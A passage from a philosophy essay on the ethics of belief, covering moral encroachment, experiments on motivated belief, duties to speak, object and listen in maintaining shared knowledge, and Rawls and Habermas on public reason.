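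Fritz illustrates the moderate version with two drivers. Ava and César each remember, not too vividly, parking legally four hours ago. If Ava is wrong, she may get a written warning. César has just heard that a deranged traffic officer will kill five people if he finds César's car parked illegally. They have the same evidence, but it seems that Ava may know her car is legally parked while César does not.

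A critic might say that the officer is no more relevant to the truth than a bribe. If a demon offered to give a million dollars to charity if you stopped believing that 2 + 2 = 4, you would have a moral reason to stop but no reason to doubt the sum. Fritz answers that believing something means treating the question as settled in later reasoning, so it makes sense to ask what would happen if the belief were false. César naturally wonders whether he is misremembering, whereas the demon's offer only makes you wish you could get rid of the belief.

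### Raising the standard from 80 to 95 per cent

Suppose the evidence makes it 90 per cent likely that a councillor missed last month's planning meeting, and also 90 per cent likely that he took money from a builder. Suppose too that a belief ordinarily needs a probability of at least 80 per cent. A mistake about the meeting would do little damage, but a mistake about the money could cost an innocent man his post and his friends, so for that belief the required level rises to 95 per cent. Moral encroachment then has these results:

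1. A resident who has this evidence may believe that the councillor missed the meeting, since 90 is more than 80.
2. She should withhold judgment on whether he took the money, since 90 is less than 95.
3. She should remain 90 per cent confident of each claim.

In the threshold formula, she now treats a false belief as 19 times as bad as a true belief is good, up from 4 times.

The extra demand is moderate. At 90 per cent, the odds that the councillor is guilty are 9 to 1, and at 95 per cent they are 19 to 1. To get from one to the other, she needs one more independent piece of evidence that is a little over twice as likely to turn up if he is guilty as if he is innocent. An unexplained payment that was three times as likely if he is guilty would bring the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent.

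Her confidence should stay at 90 per cent, because the harm of a false accusation is not evidence that the accusation is false. If she lowered her confidence in his guilt to 70 per cent because of that harm, she would have to raise her confidence in his innocence from 10 to 30 per cent without any new evidence for it. She also needs the accurate figure to decide what to do. A 90 per cent chance of corruption is ample reason to ask for an audit, but it doesn't justify announcing the figure at a public meeting. That would injure him almost as much as a flat accusation, so the duties that govern speech still apply.

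The radical version faces a difficulty if moral stakes affect only belief and not confidence. Fritz imagines a waiter, Aidan, whose evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that any given black diner will tip less than 20 per cent. When a black family comes in, he becomes 80 per cent confident that they will tip badly. The family could resent this as much as an outright belief, even though his evidence supports exactly that level of confidence. Fritz and Jackson (2020), in *Belief, credence, and moral encroachment*, develop the point into a dilemma. The usual grounds for saying that a belief wrongs someone are that the person feels wronged, that an apology seems due and that the reasoning is racist. All of these apply to confidence too. Anyone who thinks these grounds make the belief irrational should either say the same of the confidence or give up the claim about both, and Fritz and Jackson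 prefer to give it up.

A defender of the radical version can answer that belief treats a question as settled while confidence leaves it open, so Aidan, who is only 80 per cent confident, is still prepared to find that the family tips well. This difference is real and explains why a suspicion is easier to forgive than a settled belief. But it will not satisfy a family who find that a waiter has judged them by race. The dilemma is a weaker objection to the moderate version, which never relied on the mental state itself being bad.

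### Damaging beliefs about opponents and groups

People in public debate often believe that an opponent is corrupt or hates a group of fellow citizens. These beliefs can do serious harm if they are false, so if moral encroachment is true, people need more evidence for them than they usually have.

The view also applies when people judge an individual by her party. Suppose a sound poll finds that 80 per cent of a party's supporters hold some ugly opinion. Anyone who assumes that a supporter they meet holds it will be wrong one time in five. If everyone in town reasons this way, the fifth who don't hold the opinion will be misjudged by everyone they meet. Fritz says that Moss and Bolinger both stress a danger of this kind, that people who form beliefs from group statistics risk acting on them and so adding to a harmful shared practice. According to moral encroachment, the poll can be accurate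 and still not be enough to settle what this supporter thinks, though asking her may be enough.

Withholding judgment can also do harm, as in Magnus's example of a governor who may be corrupt, so high stakes might seem to lower the standard of evidence instead of raising it. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* describes a similar problem, in which high moral stakes appear to make belief in some racial generalisations easier to justify. In the councillor's case, a good reply is that an audit can protect the town without anyone believing in advance that he is guilty. This reply is weaker where no further inquiry is possible and people have to take a side.

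A more practical problem is that each side judges the stakes for itself. A partisan can notice every harm that a false charge would do to her own candidate, and every harm that an undetected crime by the other candidate would do to the country. She may then demand 99 per cent confidence before believing a charge against her own candidate but only 60 per cent for one against the other, and feel scrupulous about both. Moral encroachment does not recommend this double standard, but she can use the view to excuse it. A fair test is whether she would require the same evidence for the same charge against someone she supports.

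Basu also tentatively suggests that even a true belief can wrong someone. Her example is doxing, which means publishing someone's private details online, often to punish or intimidate them. A stranger who later searches for the victim's name and learns those details adds to the violation of privacy, even though he published nothing and his new beliefs are true. If Basu is right, more evidence would not remove the wrong. The case at least gives people a good reason not to search for such details.

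### What evidentialists say instead

Evidentialists can condemn the woman at the Cosmos Club without holding that moral stakes raise the evidence a belief needs. Basu reports that Georgi Gardiner thinks the woman erred by overlooking the possibility that Franklin was a member, which was a relevant alternative, one she had to rule out before forming a belief. Overlooking it would be a failure of reasoning whatever the moral stakes.

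Basu replies that in a club where nearly every black man worked on the staff, a purely epistemic rule might let the woman treat his being a member as a remote possibility and dismiss it. Gardiner's account can count that possibility as relevant because it was true. But Basu asks us to suppose the man had been on the staff. The woman still ought to have considered that he might be a member, and Basu thinks this is because it would have been racist not to. This is a good argument that morality affects which possibilities people ought to consider. Evidentialists can treat that as a duty of inquiry, though, and deny that it changes how much support a belief needs once the person has considered those possibilities.

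Fritz accepts moral encroachment for César but agrees with the evidentialists about most stereotypes. The regularities that bigots cite are usually weak, and most people have plenty of evidence of this, so believing the stereotypes is irrational for ordinary reasons. In the rare case where the statistic is strong, he doubts that a higher standard addresses the main wrong. A higher standard protects people from mistakes, but racial profiling is objectionable even when it is accurate. In his example, both felons and people who have never been to jail deserve not to be treated as felons because of their race.

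Schroeder argues that only false beliefs wrong people. Fritz tests this by asking when a reformed person would be relieved to learn the truth. Duane once stayed at home playing video games on a day when, for all he knew, he had promised his dying grandmother to put flowers on her grave. Years later, he would be glad to learn that he had made no such promise. But if Aidan came to regret his racist belief about the family, he would not feel better on learning that they had tipped badly. The comparison counts strongly against Schroeder. It also shows that moral encroachment fits specific accusations better than the racial cases its defenders use most. Someone who had believed the councillor corrupt on thin evidence would be relieved to find that he was, because she would not have thought ill of an innocent man.

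Another reply, from Enoch and Spectre in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, is that actions and attitudes connected with a belief may wrong you, as when your partner leaves you because they think you have been drinking, but the belief itself does not. Evidentialists can treat César's case similarly. As with Bratman's ladder, he may believe that his car is legally parked but should not accept it as a premise when five lives depend on it.

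This reply explains the cases about as well as moral encroachment does, and it has the advantage of not implying that the same evidence can justify a belief for one person but not for another. In public debate the two views usually lead to the same advice. On both, the resident should not treat the councillor's guilt as settled when she decides how to vote or what to say. They differ over whether, at 90 per cent, she may privately believe he did it.

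### Whether the view excuses people from facing facts

Jennifer Saul worries that setting morality against rationality plays into a familiar political story, in which "thought-police" stop people from facing difficult truths. Basu also takes the problem seriously. In *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (2018), she discusses the "supposedly rational racist", who points out that an unjust world provides evidence for racist beliefs. If morality forbids a belief that the evidence justifies, opponents of racism seem to be asking people to be irrational.

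Basu answers that moral encroachment reduces the conflict, because a belief that falls short of the raised standard is not justified. She no longer claims that this removes every conflict. Once the evidence passes the required level, say 95 per cent, someone who still refuses to believe cannot appeal to moral encroachment.

The better answer is that the view never permits anyone to believe the opposite of what the evidence supports. The resident who withholds judgment on the councillor must not conclude that he is honest. She must keep her 90 per cent confidence and go on listening, since new evidence could give her enough support to form a belief. Someone who stopped reading about the case because the stakes were high would be misusing the view.

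Some other philosophers do think people should sometimes go against the evidence. Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller hold that friends owe each other a more favourable view than an impartial observer would take. Whatever its merits between friends, that principle would be dangerous if party members applied it to their leaders.

In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip propose a role for morality that does not change how much evidence a belief needs. On a permissivist view, the same evidence can make more than one attitude reasonable, such as believing or withholding belief, and moral considerations can then favour one of them. This leaves little room to reject unwelcome facts on moral grounds, because moral considerations can favour only attitudes that the evidence already allows. The approach is not open to someone who thinks that the evidence always settles which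 attitude is right.

### When people think morality justifies going beyond the evidence

In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, the psychologists Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) tested what people without a philosophical theory think about this. In their first experiment, 839 US adults recruited online each read one of six stories in which the evidence pointed to an unwelcome conclusion and a moral consideration favoured a more hopeful one. In one story, Adam hears that police have found cocaine in the college room of his old friend John. John asks Adam to believe that the cocaine isn't his, but Adam then learns that John has no roommate and has been seen with drug dealers.

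Participants first estimated what an advanced AI would conclude if it had all of Adam's information and no attachments. They then said what Adam ought to believe. The table gives the average answers as the percentage probability that the hopeful belief is true.

| Hopeful belief | Most accurate estimate | What the person ought to believe |
|---|---|---|
| A badly behaved new pupil will behave well tomorrow | 17 | 25 |
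| A husband will survive a rare cancer | 24 | 36 |
| John is innocent | 39 | 44 |
| A newlywed couple will stay married | 49 | 68 |
| An approaching black man is not dangerous, in an area with a high rate of gang membership | 30 | 39 |
| An approaching woman is a surgeon, at a practice where most surgeons are men | 30 | 31 |

The difference was reliable in every story except the last. Overall, 53 per cent of participants said that the character should be more hopeful than the evidence warranted. Participants also gave the range of estimates they considered consistent with the evidence. On average, they set the bottom of the range at 19 for both the AI and the human character, but the top at 50 for the AI and 54 for the human, so they extended the human's range only in the hopeful direction. About 17 per cent of all participants recommended a belief outside the range they had given.

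The second experiment, with 1,021 people, compared two characters who had the same information. One was close to the person in question and had a moral reason for hope, while the other merely preferred the hopeful belief. When both adopted the hopeful belief, participants rated the close character's belief as more justified (5.02 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale) and as better supported by the evidence (3.87 against 3.37). When both followed the evidence instead, participants rated the close character's belief as slightly less justified (5.04 against 5.30). This pattern appeared in all four stories except the one about the pupil.

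Perhaps participants assumed that the close character knew something extra. The third experiment, which used only the marriage story, controlled for this by analysing only the 142 of 233 participants who credited the husband and his friend with nearly the same evidence. These participants thought the evidence made divorce about 60 per cent likely, yet they rated the husband as more justified in believing that the chance of divorce was zero (5.24) than in believing that it was 70 per cent (4.05). For the friend, the two ratings were almost equal (4.74 and 4.62).

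These findings show what people approve of, not whether their reasoning is sound. They also show that people let morality affect more than moderate moral encroachment does. Participants in the first experiment answered on a scale of probability, so when they said that Adam should be more hopeful, they were changing how confident he should be, which the moderate view says moral stakes do not affect. In a later paper, Cusimano and Lombrozo report that people also reason this way about their own beliefs, and feel justified in holding morally desirable beliefs for which they think they lack evidence.

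None of the stories in the first paper was about politics, and the recommended beliefs stayed fairly close to the evidence. Still, a voter who sees a politician as one of her own might give him the benefit of the doubt, as Adam does with John, and think this is decent of her. Telling her she is biased may not change her mind if she thinks loyalty justifies the bias.

### What the higher standard means for the waterworks

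The resident's accusation has a 36 per cent chance of being true, which is too low to justify believing it even without moral encroachment. Moral encroachment raises the evidence needed further, because a false charge of concealment would seriously harm the manager.

The view would make a difference if her evidence improved. Suppose a former employee gave her a memo that made the cover-up 90 per cent likely. An undemanding evidentialist would let her believe it. On the moderate view, she should still withhold judgment and take the memo to someone who can check it before she names anyone. The moderate view gives better advice, although she could act the same way while believing the charge, if she declined to rely on it. Like Clifford's island accusers, she would have a charge that a fair inquiry could test.

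The higher standard also applies to the engineer who runs the plant. Fritz and Jackson describe a shipbuilder whose evidence makes it only 85 per cent likely that her ship is seaworthy. She therefore should not send passengers out in it or, on this view, believe that it is safe. An engineer who is 90 per cent confident that the water is clean is in much the same position, because people will drink contaminated water if he is wrong. He should not tell the meeting that the water is safe until he has tested it.

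## The view that everyone must help maintain shared knowledge

A demand for stronger evidence protects people from false accusations, but it also gives anyone with a doubt a reason to keep quiet. Some philosophers think that keeping quiet can be a moral failing too. In their view, people owe it to one another to share what they know, correct errors and listen, because they all draw on the same knowledge. Hrishikesh Joshi (2021), in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, calls this shared store the epistemic commons. Clifford used a similar idea of a common inheritance to argue that people should believe only on good evidence, and Joshi uses the commons to argue that they should also speak up.

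### Why shared knowledge is only partly like a fishery

People often overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as zips. When the psychologists Leon Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to explain such objects in detail, many could not, and they then rated their own understanding much lower. Joshi suggests that people confuse what they know with what they could easily look up. They also depend on others to tell them which questions are open. He imagines a teenager in a religious village where everyone dismisses the theory of evolution. The library has a book by Darwin, but she is busy and has no particular reason to open it.

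A fishery is the standard example of a common resource. Each crew gains by catching more, but if they all do so, the stock collapses. Joshi and Robin McKenna (2024) note in *The Duty to Listen* that shared knowledge is only roughly like a fishery, because a fish that one person catches is gone, whereas a fact that one person learns is still there for everyone else. But a community has limited time and memory, so it can't notice and remember everything. If a town spends its meeting on a false rumour, it has less time to discuss its leaking pipes.

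Pollution is a closer comparison, since bad information can spoil a community's knowledge as waste spoils a lake. But a lake will often recover if people leave it alone, while knowledge that nobody uses or questions tends to decay. John Stuart Mill worried about this decay in *On Liberty* (1859).

### Mill's case for contested opinion

Mill gives two reasons for wanting people to challenge accepted opinions. One is that we can be confident in an opinion only if people are free to challenge it. He wrote that even our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Few of his readers could check Newton's physics, but they could trust it because anyone who found a mistake was free to publish it, and nobody yet had. (Einstein later showed that Newton's laws are only approximately true.) As Joshi points out, if Newton's critics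 had expected to lose their jobs, an outsider could have learned nothing from their silence.

Mill's other reason is that without opponents who contest an opinion "vigorously and earnestly", most people will hold it "in the manner of a prejudice", with little understanding of why it is right, even if it is wholly true. This is less convincing as a general rule, because a good teacher can explain why the earth is round, and address the objections, without finding anyone who thinks it is flat. The argument about confidence requires only that critics be free to speak and that some would make the effort.

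Legal freedom may not be enough for everyone to help maintain shared knowledge. Mill observed that public opinion can silence people who depend on others for a living as effectively as the law can.

### The duty to speak one's mind

Joshi illustrates the harm such silence can do with a case about three engineers who look after a dam. All of them know that its materials are good and its design is sound overall. One also knows that rainfall upstream has been unusually high, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. The townspeople are proud of the dam and dislike anyone who doubts it. Each engineer reasonably concludes from her own evidence that the dam will hold, so she sees no point in making herself unpopular by mentioning the problem she knows about. But their combined evidence shows that the dam will break.

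To see how this is possible, suppose the shared evidence makes the odds 99 to 1 that the dam will hold. Suppose also that each worrying fact is independent of the others and ten times more likely to turn up if the dam will break than if it will hold.

1. An engineer who knows one worrying fact divides the odds by 10. They are now 9.9 to 1, so she is about 91 per cent confident that the dam will hold.
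2. Someone who knew all three facts would divide the odds by 10 three times, to 99 to 1,000, and would be about 91 per cent confident that it will break.

With these figures, each engineer should still speak up, since a 9 per cent chance of a burst dam is alarming. The mechanism is more dangerous when no single fact seems urgent. Joshi uses it to explain party loyalty. Alice has strong evidence against her party's view on crime, Bob against its view on the minimum wage, and Claire against its view on abortion. Each thinks the party is right about everything else and keeps quiet to avoid helping its opponents. As a result, all three think the party is more reliable than it is.

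Joshi and McKenna set out his argument roughly as follows:

1. The epistemic commons is a common good, which benefits everyone.
2. Because it is a common good, everyone has a duty to help maintain it.
3. Maintaining it sometimes requires people to speak their minds, even under social pressure to conform.
4. So everyone has a duty to speak their mind, though not on every occasion and not at any cost.

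"Speaking your mind" here means sharing evidence rather than announcing opinions. For example, the duty doesn't require anyone to tell a grandmother that her Christmas sweater is ugly. Hannon's *Is There a Duty to Speak Your Mind?* lists further conditions that Joshi accepts. The matter must be important enough, and the speaker must share evidence in good faith, without selecting only the misleading parts.

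Hannon objects that Joshi ties the duty too closely to social pressure. An engineer who doubts that the dam is safe and would lose nothing by speaking up surely ought to do so, and the less she would lose, the less excuse she has for silence. The objection seems right. Social pressure indicates where evidence is likely to be missing, but the reason to supply that evidence is that other people need it.

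His worry about "testimonial garbage" is more serious. If the duty covers only what really is evidence, people will often be unable to tell whether they have any. If it covers whatever seems to them to be evidence, a sincere conspiracy theorist has a duty to spread his theory. The best answer is to combine this duty with the duty to inquire and with the rule suggested earlier for reposting, that people say where a claim came from and whether they have checked it, because claims labeled this way do much less damage to shared knowledge.

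### The duty to object

People also have to object to some of what others say. Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *The Duty to Object*, imagines hearing someone at a departmental gathering say that a colleague plagiarised part of his book, which she knows is only a rumour. She thinks she ought to say so, even if nobody is likely to change their mind. The duty is partly moral, because the rumour could ruin him. Lackey holds that it is also partly epistemic, since we would fault someone who let a colleague keep trusting an inaccurate data set even if no practical harm would follow.

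The duty to help maintain shared knowledge depends on what others have done, unlike the duty to keep a promise. If Bill and I both promise to visit Rose in hospital, his visit doesn't excuse me from mine. But if Bill has already corrected a false statement, I may not need to repeat the correction, and repeating it may be unkind to a speaker who is already embarrassed. My duty is more pressing if nobody has corrected the statement.

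The duty to object also depends on who is speaking. Lackey cites a 2016 experiment in which Kevin Munger used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke users for racist harassment. Users significantly reduced their use of slurs when the rebuke came from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. Lackey concludes that a tenured white male professor has a stronger duty to object to a sexist remark than a junior black female colleague, because people are more likely to heed him and he risks less.

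People soon stop listening to someone who objects to everything, so each person can make only a limited number of effective objections. Lackey argues that the audience's attention isn't the only limit, since 35 objections from one person carry less weight than the same 35 from different people. Frequent objectors do have to choose which objections to make, but listeners who dismiss the thirty-fifth without considering it may also be at fault.

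### The duty to listen

A speaker can't improve what a community knows if nobody listens. Joshi and McKenna therefore keep the first two steps of the argument for speaking and continue:

3. Maintaining the epistemic commons requires people to listen well, even to views with which they strongly disagree.
4. So everyone has a duty to be a good listener, again with exceptions.

A good listener pays attention, criticizes constructively, and is willing to change her mind. She points out when an argument is invalid or when something else could explain the observations. She then helps to repair the argument, perhaps by supplying a missing premise or better evidence, even if she ends up rejecting the conclusion.

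Joshi and McKenna think people should pay particular attention to speakers whom others ignore, because any good reasons those speakers have are the most likely to have gone unheard. In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, Ignaz Semmelweis suggested that women were dying in childbirth at a Vienna hospital because doctors were not washing their hands. The doctors took offence and changed nothing. Joshi and McKenna admit that many ignored speakers have nothing useful to say, so their rule is to listen to such speakers without assuming they are right.

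### What "imperfect" means, and when the duties lapse

Lackey describes the duty to object as imperfect, and Joshi and McKenna say the same of the duties to speak and listen. An imperfect duty leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it. The usual example is charity, where people must give something but may choose the cause, and it is good to give more than required. Joshi and McKenna also call the duties to speak and listen prima facie, meaning that other considerations can outweigh them.

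The duties weaken or lapse in several circumstances:

- Speaking would bring severe harm, such as death or the loss of a job. Some loss of popularity is not enough.
- The matter is trivial, or the conversation is not an attempt to find out what is true. Nobody has to correct a joke.
- Other people have already made the point or are already considering it.
- The listener knows too little to help. A philosopher has little duty to follow debates about steelmaking, while a metallurgist has a strong one.
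- Experts have already taken the evidence into account. They need not hear every novice who disagrees with them, though they should listen when a reliable source brings contrary evidence.

Sometimes you can't choose which mistake to correct or when. In Lackey's example, a researcher at a cancer conference praises a treatment that you have tested for three years and found useless and often harmful. You can't fulfill your duty by correcting some other mistake next month. Lackey calls correcting the researcher an epistemic rescue, comparing it to pulling a drowning child out of a pond, and contrasts it with the general duty to give epistemic aid.

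Lackey disagrees with Joshi and McKenna about what people must do when others fail to do their part. Joshi and McKenna argue from fairness, so they think nobody has to do more than a fair share, and that the duty to listen may be weak if hardly anyone else is listening. Lackey rejects any such limit on the duty to object. Suppose you and another witness know that neither of two suspects committed a murder, and the other witness says nothing. If you do only your share and clear one suspect, the police may infer that the other is guilty. Lackey is right about cases like this, but the fairness limit is more plausible for routine upkeep of shared knowledge, such as answering questions on an internet forum when doing so has become a chore.

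### Why people may reason better together

Joshi and McKenna support the duty to listen with a theory from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments with others. People tend to look for reasons that favour what they already think, and to stop when they find a passable one. This would be a strange defect if reasoning had evolved to help individuals find the truth alone. But people are much more demanding when they judge other people's arguments than when they produce their own, so each side can leave the search for objections to the other, which saves everyone effort.

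Experiments with the Wason selection task fit this account. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

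*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) collects the results of three earlier studies. In one, about 9 per cent of people solved the task alone and 70 per cent solved it in groups, compared with 9 and 50 per cent in another study and 20 and 63 per cent in the third.

Perhaps one member of each successful group already knew the answer and the rest adopted it. As a rough check, if 9 per cent of people can solve the task alone, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38 per cent. A success rate of 70 per cent would then mean that many groups found an answer that none of their members would have found alone. If 20 per cent can solve it alone, the chance rises to 67 per cent, so the third result may show only that good answers spread. Even then, listeners must be able to recognise a good answer. In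 a related reasoning problem, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues found that the exchange of arguments explained the groups' success better than the members' confidence did.

*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argument* reports six studies in which every sample, including one of psychologists who study reasoning, underestimated how much discussion helps with the task.

However, the task is a poor model of politics, because it has one correct answer that people can demonstrate to each other, and nobody minds which cards are right. Mercier and Sperber themselves expect discussion to lead to groupthink when people start with the same view, and to polarisation when they start with different goals.

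Massolo and colleagues also found a limit to the benefits of group discussion, in a task where prior beliefs matter. They asked 239 Argentinian students to judge whether arguments were valid, either alone or in groups of three to five. Groups were better at recognising valid arguments (81 per cent correct against 68), but no better at rejecting invalid ones (70 against 74). They did worst with invalid arguments whose conclusions were believable. One example was that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. Of two such arguments, people working alone judged 1.22 correctly on average and groups 0.99. This difference is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test counted all 120 group members separately although each group agreed on its answers. But a second study also found no improvement on invalid arguments. When everyone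 in a group already likes the conclusion, there may be nobody to criticise the argument.

### Whether one person's contribution is too small to matter

Economists since Anthony Downs have argued that it can be rational for a voter to remain ignorant. Suppose the right decision about a new treatment plant is worth $1,000 to each of a town's 5,000 residents, and one vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome. If a voter studies the question for ten hours and changes her vote from the wrong side to the right one, her own expected gain is $1, less than she would earn by spending those hours at work.

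This calculation counts only her own benefit. The expected gain to the whole town is 5,000 times as large, or $5,000, which is a good return on ten hours. But if the vote is certain to be lopsided, the expected gain almost vanishes for everyone, and a defender of the duty needs another reason. Joshi and McKenna appeal to fairness, arguing that people who rely on knowledge that others maintain without contributing to it are free riders, like a flatmate who never washes up. They also cite Julia Nefsky's view that a person can help bring about a result without making the difference, as each supporter does when a candidate wins by half a million votes.

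Sharing evidence differs from voting because a single test result can change every vote in the room, while a vote counts only once, however good the reasons for it. Joshi and McKenna use the term "bottleneck" for cases where a piece of information can reach others only through one person, whose contribution may then be decisive. Joshi also appeals to Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often went along with a group's obviously wrong answer but did so far less often when even one other person dissented.

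Hannon replies that Joshi is too optimistic, because people often explain away evidence against views they care about and distrust anyone from the other side. He grants that a speaker may still persuade moderates who are listening. That is enough to justify a duty to speak at many public meetings, but not at every family dinner.

The economists' argument does show that nobody can study everything, so it supports the freedom to choose that comes with an imperfect duty. But a person who reasonably stays ignorant of a question should not make confident claims about it.

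### Whether biased advocates serve the group better

If Mercier and Sperber are right, a group may learn more from stubborn advocates than from careful people who see both sides. An advocate keeps looking for evidence after a cautious person would have given up. Hannon cites Imre Lakatos's view that small dogmatic groups can help a scientific community as a whole. He adds that if one community discourages arguments against abortion and another discourages arguments for it, society may still hear both. Even a contrarian who believes none of his own objections can break up a false consensus and encourage people with real doubts to speak.

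Groups can also reason well when their members are self-interested. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced group discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions in which participants had conflicting incentives. Participants learned as much as people in cooperative groups did. But the auctions pooled information and gave participants feedback through their payoffs. In politics, someone who backs a bad policy may never find out that it was bad, and other people may suffer the consequences.

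The argument supports bias in searching for evidence, but not in judging it. Somebody has to weigh the evidence that advocates produce, and if everyone is an advocate, nobody is left to judge it impartially. Advocates can also do their work without believing more than the evidence supports. A barrister, for example, accepts for the purposes of the trial that her client is innocent, without necessarily believing it. Clifford's cautious believer can therefore argue a case as hard as anyone, if she discloses that she is doing so and does not hide the evidence against it.

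### Whether free exchange favours truth

Lisa Herzog (2024) argues in *Citizen Knowledge* that the metaphor of a marketplace of ideas fails. Defenders of free speech often use it to describe public debate, in which they say true ideas drive out false ones as good products drive out bad. One reason to agree with Herzog is that someone who adopts a false theory about smoking may not learn of the mistake for forty years, far longer than it takes to find out that a kettle is bad.

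The tobacco industry relied on that delay. As Herzog recounts, drawing on Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was accumulating by the 1940s. The companies delayed regulation for decades by paying the few scientists who doubted the link, seeking out famous names from unrelated fields, sending booklets to thousands of doctors, and using journalists' habit of reporting both sides. They exploited the openness to doubt on which science depends, without silencing anyone, and filled the commons with contributions that looked like answers to Mill's "standing invitation".

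Mill's argument about confidence still holds in this case, because it treats open criticism as necessary for trust without assuming that truth will win. But the duties to speak and listen are not enough, since a listener who patiently hears out every paid doubter is doing what the industry hoped. People also need to know who is paying a speaker, and they need institutions that reward finding mistakes. Joshi thinks physics and chemistry do this well, since a scientist who overturns an accepted hypothesis can expect publication, grants and perhaps a Nobel Prize.

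Joshi and McKenna concede that many of the problems are structural, but reply that good institutions still need individuals who do their part. They are right, since peer review, for example, needs careful reviewers. But where institutions are bad, a citizen may do more to maintain shared knowledge by supporting a rule that makes speakers disclose their funding than by listening to more speakers.

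### What the speaker and the audience owe in the hall

The dam case shows why the resident ought to tell the meeting that her neighbour is ill, even though the illness alone is weak evidence. Someone else in the hall may have noticed brown water, and a third person may know that a water main burst last week. If each of them waits for proof, nobody will put the three facts together. The resident has no such duty to repeat the charge of a cover-up, for which she has only the stranger's word.

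Her neighbours owe it to her to hear her out and to ask how long the illness has lasted, whether anyone else has been ill, and who the stranger is. They can also help her turn a bad accusation into a useful question about the test results. A doctor in the audience has a stronger duty to do this than a retired bus driver, and the engineer who runs the plant has the strongest duty, even if he thinks her suspicions are unfair.

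If one person at the meeting knows that the same stranger invented a story about the school last year, she has to say so, because no one else can. Once she has, the others don't all need to repeat it. If the manager produces sound results and the resident returns next month with the same charge and nothing new to support it, the others at the meeting may politely move on.

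## The view that citizens should offer reasons others can accept

The duties to speak and listen help people find out what is true, but they do not settle when a majority may act on its conclusions to raise a neighbour's bills or close a business. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that a majority using this power owes the losing side reasons it could reasonably accept. He argued that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion, morality and how to live, even when they reason well, so a law based only on one group's faith or philosophy imposes that group's view on everyone else.

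### Whom the duty binds

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, calls this obligation the duty of civility. It binds judges most strictly, but it also applies to legislators, other government officials, candidates for office and their campaign managers. Ordinary citizens fulfil it by asking which laws they would support, and for what reasons, if they were legislators, and by opposing officials who ignore it. The duty does not apply to discussion in churches, universities, clubs or the media. Rawls insists that it is a moral rather than a legal duty, because a legal one would violate freedom of speech.

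It also covers only constitutional essentials, such as who may vote and which basic rights citizens have, and matters of basic justice, such as how society distributes income and wealth. On other questions, Rawls lets citizens and legislators vote on their wider convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* reports the complaints that this line is hard to draw, because almost everything a government does affects someone's rights or resources, and that Rawls gives no well-developed reason for drawing it there. The second complaint seems right, since someone put out of business by an ordinary regulation can also reasonably ask for a justification.

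### Why the duty limits reasons and leaves beliefs alone

Under Rawls's test, anyone who proposes terms of cooperation must believe that others, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably agree to them. Others must be able to accept the reasons offered, not just understand them. The theologian Michael Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but nobody could reasonably expect him to accept Calvin's reasons.

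Calvin could have passed this test and still believed Servetus was a heretic. Rawls expects citizens to keep their "comprehensive doctrines", his term for religious, philosophical and moral outlooks, and to find in them their own grounds for supporting shared political values. He says these doctrines need not be logically correct or "evidentially supportable", which Clifford would have disputed. On Rawls's view, a legislator may believe without any evidence that God made everyone equal, provided she can also defend equal voting rights on grounds an atheist could share.

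Rawls treats secular philosophy the same way as religion. He thinks a legislator may not justify a ban on homosexual relations by arguing on religious grounds that they are sinful, or on philosophical grounds that they are unworthy of human beings. Lawmakers should ask whether the ban would infringe the civil rights of equal citizens.

Rawls still allows people to introduce religious reasons into political debate at any time, so long as sufficient political reasons follow "in due course", a condition he calls the proviso. A candidate can defend help for the poor with the parable of the Good Samaritan, but at some point someone must also defend it by appeal to political values such as fair opportunity. Rawls thinks the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met this condition, however religious their speeches were, because their doctrines supported equal liberty. He does not settle how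 soon the political reasons must follow or who must supply them.

### Religious critics and Habermas's filter

Some arguments have no ready public version. First Things' *Tyranny of Public Reason* reports Michael Sandel's complaint that, under Rawls's rules, someone who believes that a fetus is a child could not try to persuade others of this in a campaign or a legislature. Rawls's proviso lets her make the argument if she also offers a public one, but her whole case may rest on the claim about the fetus.

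The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objects more strongly to this view. Many religious people believe that they must base their decisions about justice on their faith. Requiring them to find some other basis makes them divide their lives in a way their religion forbids, while many secular citizens face no such demand. Wolterstorff also doubts that respect requires shared reasons. A person can show respect by giving her real reasons, listening to other people's, and addressing each opponent's particular concerns. People also disagree about justice as persistently as they disagree about God, so shared principles may settle very little.

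Rawls can answer the last point, because he expects disagreement about justice and asks only that each side argue from some reasonable conception of it. The point about the burden on believers is harder for him to answer. Telling a believer she may keep her beliefs does not help if she believes she must vote on religious grounds. But a citizen who must obey a law that rests only on someone else's scripture also has a serious complaint. The fairest compromise is to ask more of officials, who have chosen to act for everybody, than of private citizens.

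The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed something close to this. He would let citizens argue in purely religious terms in informal public debate, even if they can't think of a secular equivalent. But parliaments, courts and government departments must justify their decisions in language accessible to everyone, so people must translate religious reasons into general ones before these institutions can use them. For example, the belief that God made human beings in his image can become the principle that every human being has equal dignity. Habermas asks secular citizens to help with the translation and to stay open to the possibility that religious contributions contain some truth. He is stricter than Rawls about debate inside parliament, where he would let the presiding officer strike religious justifications from the record.

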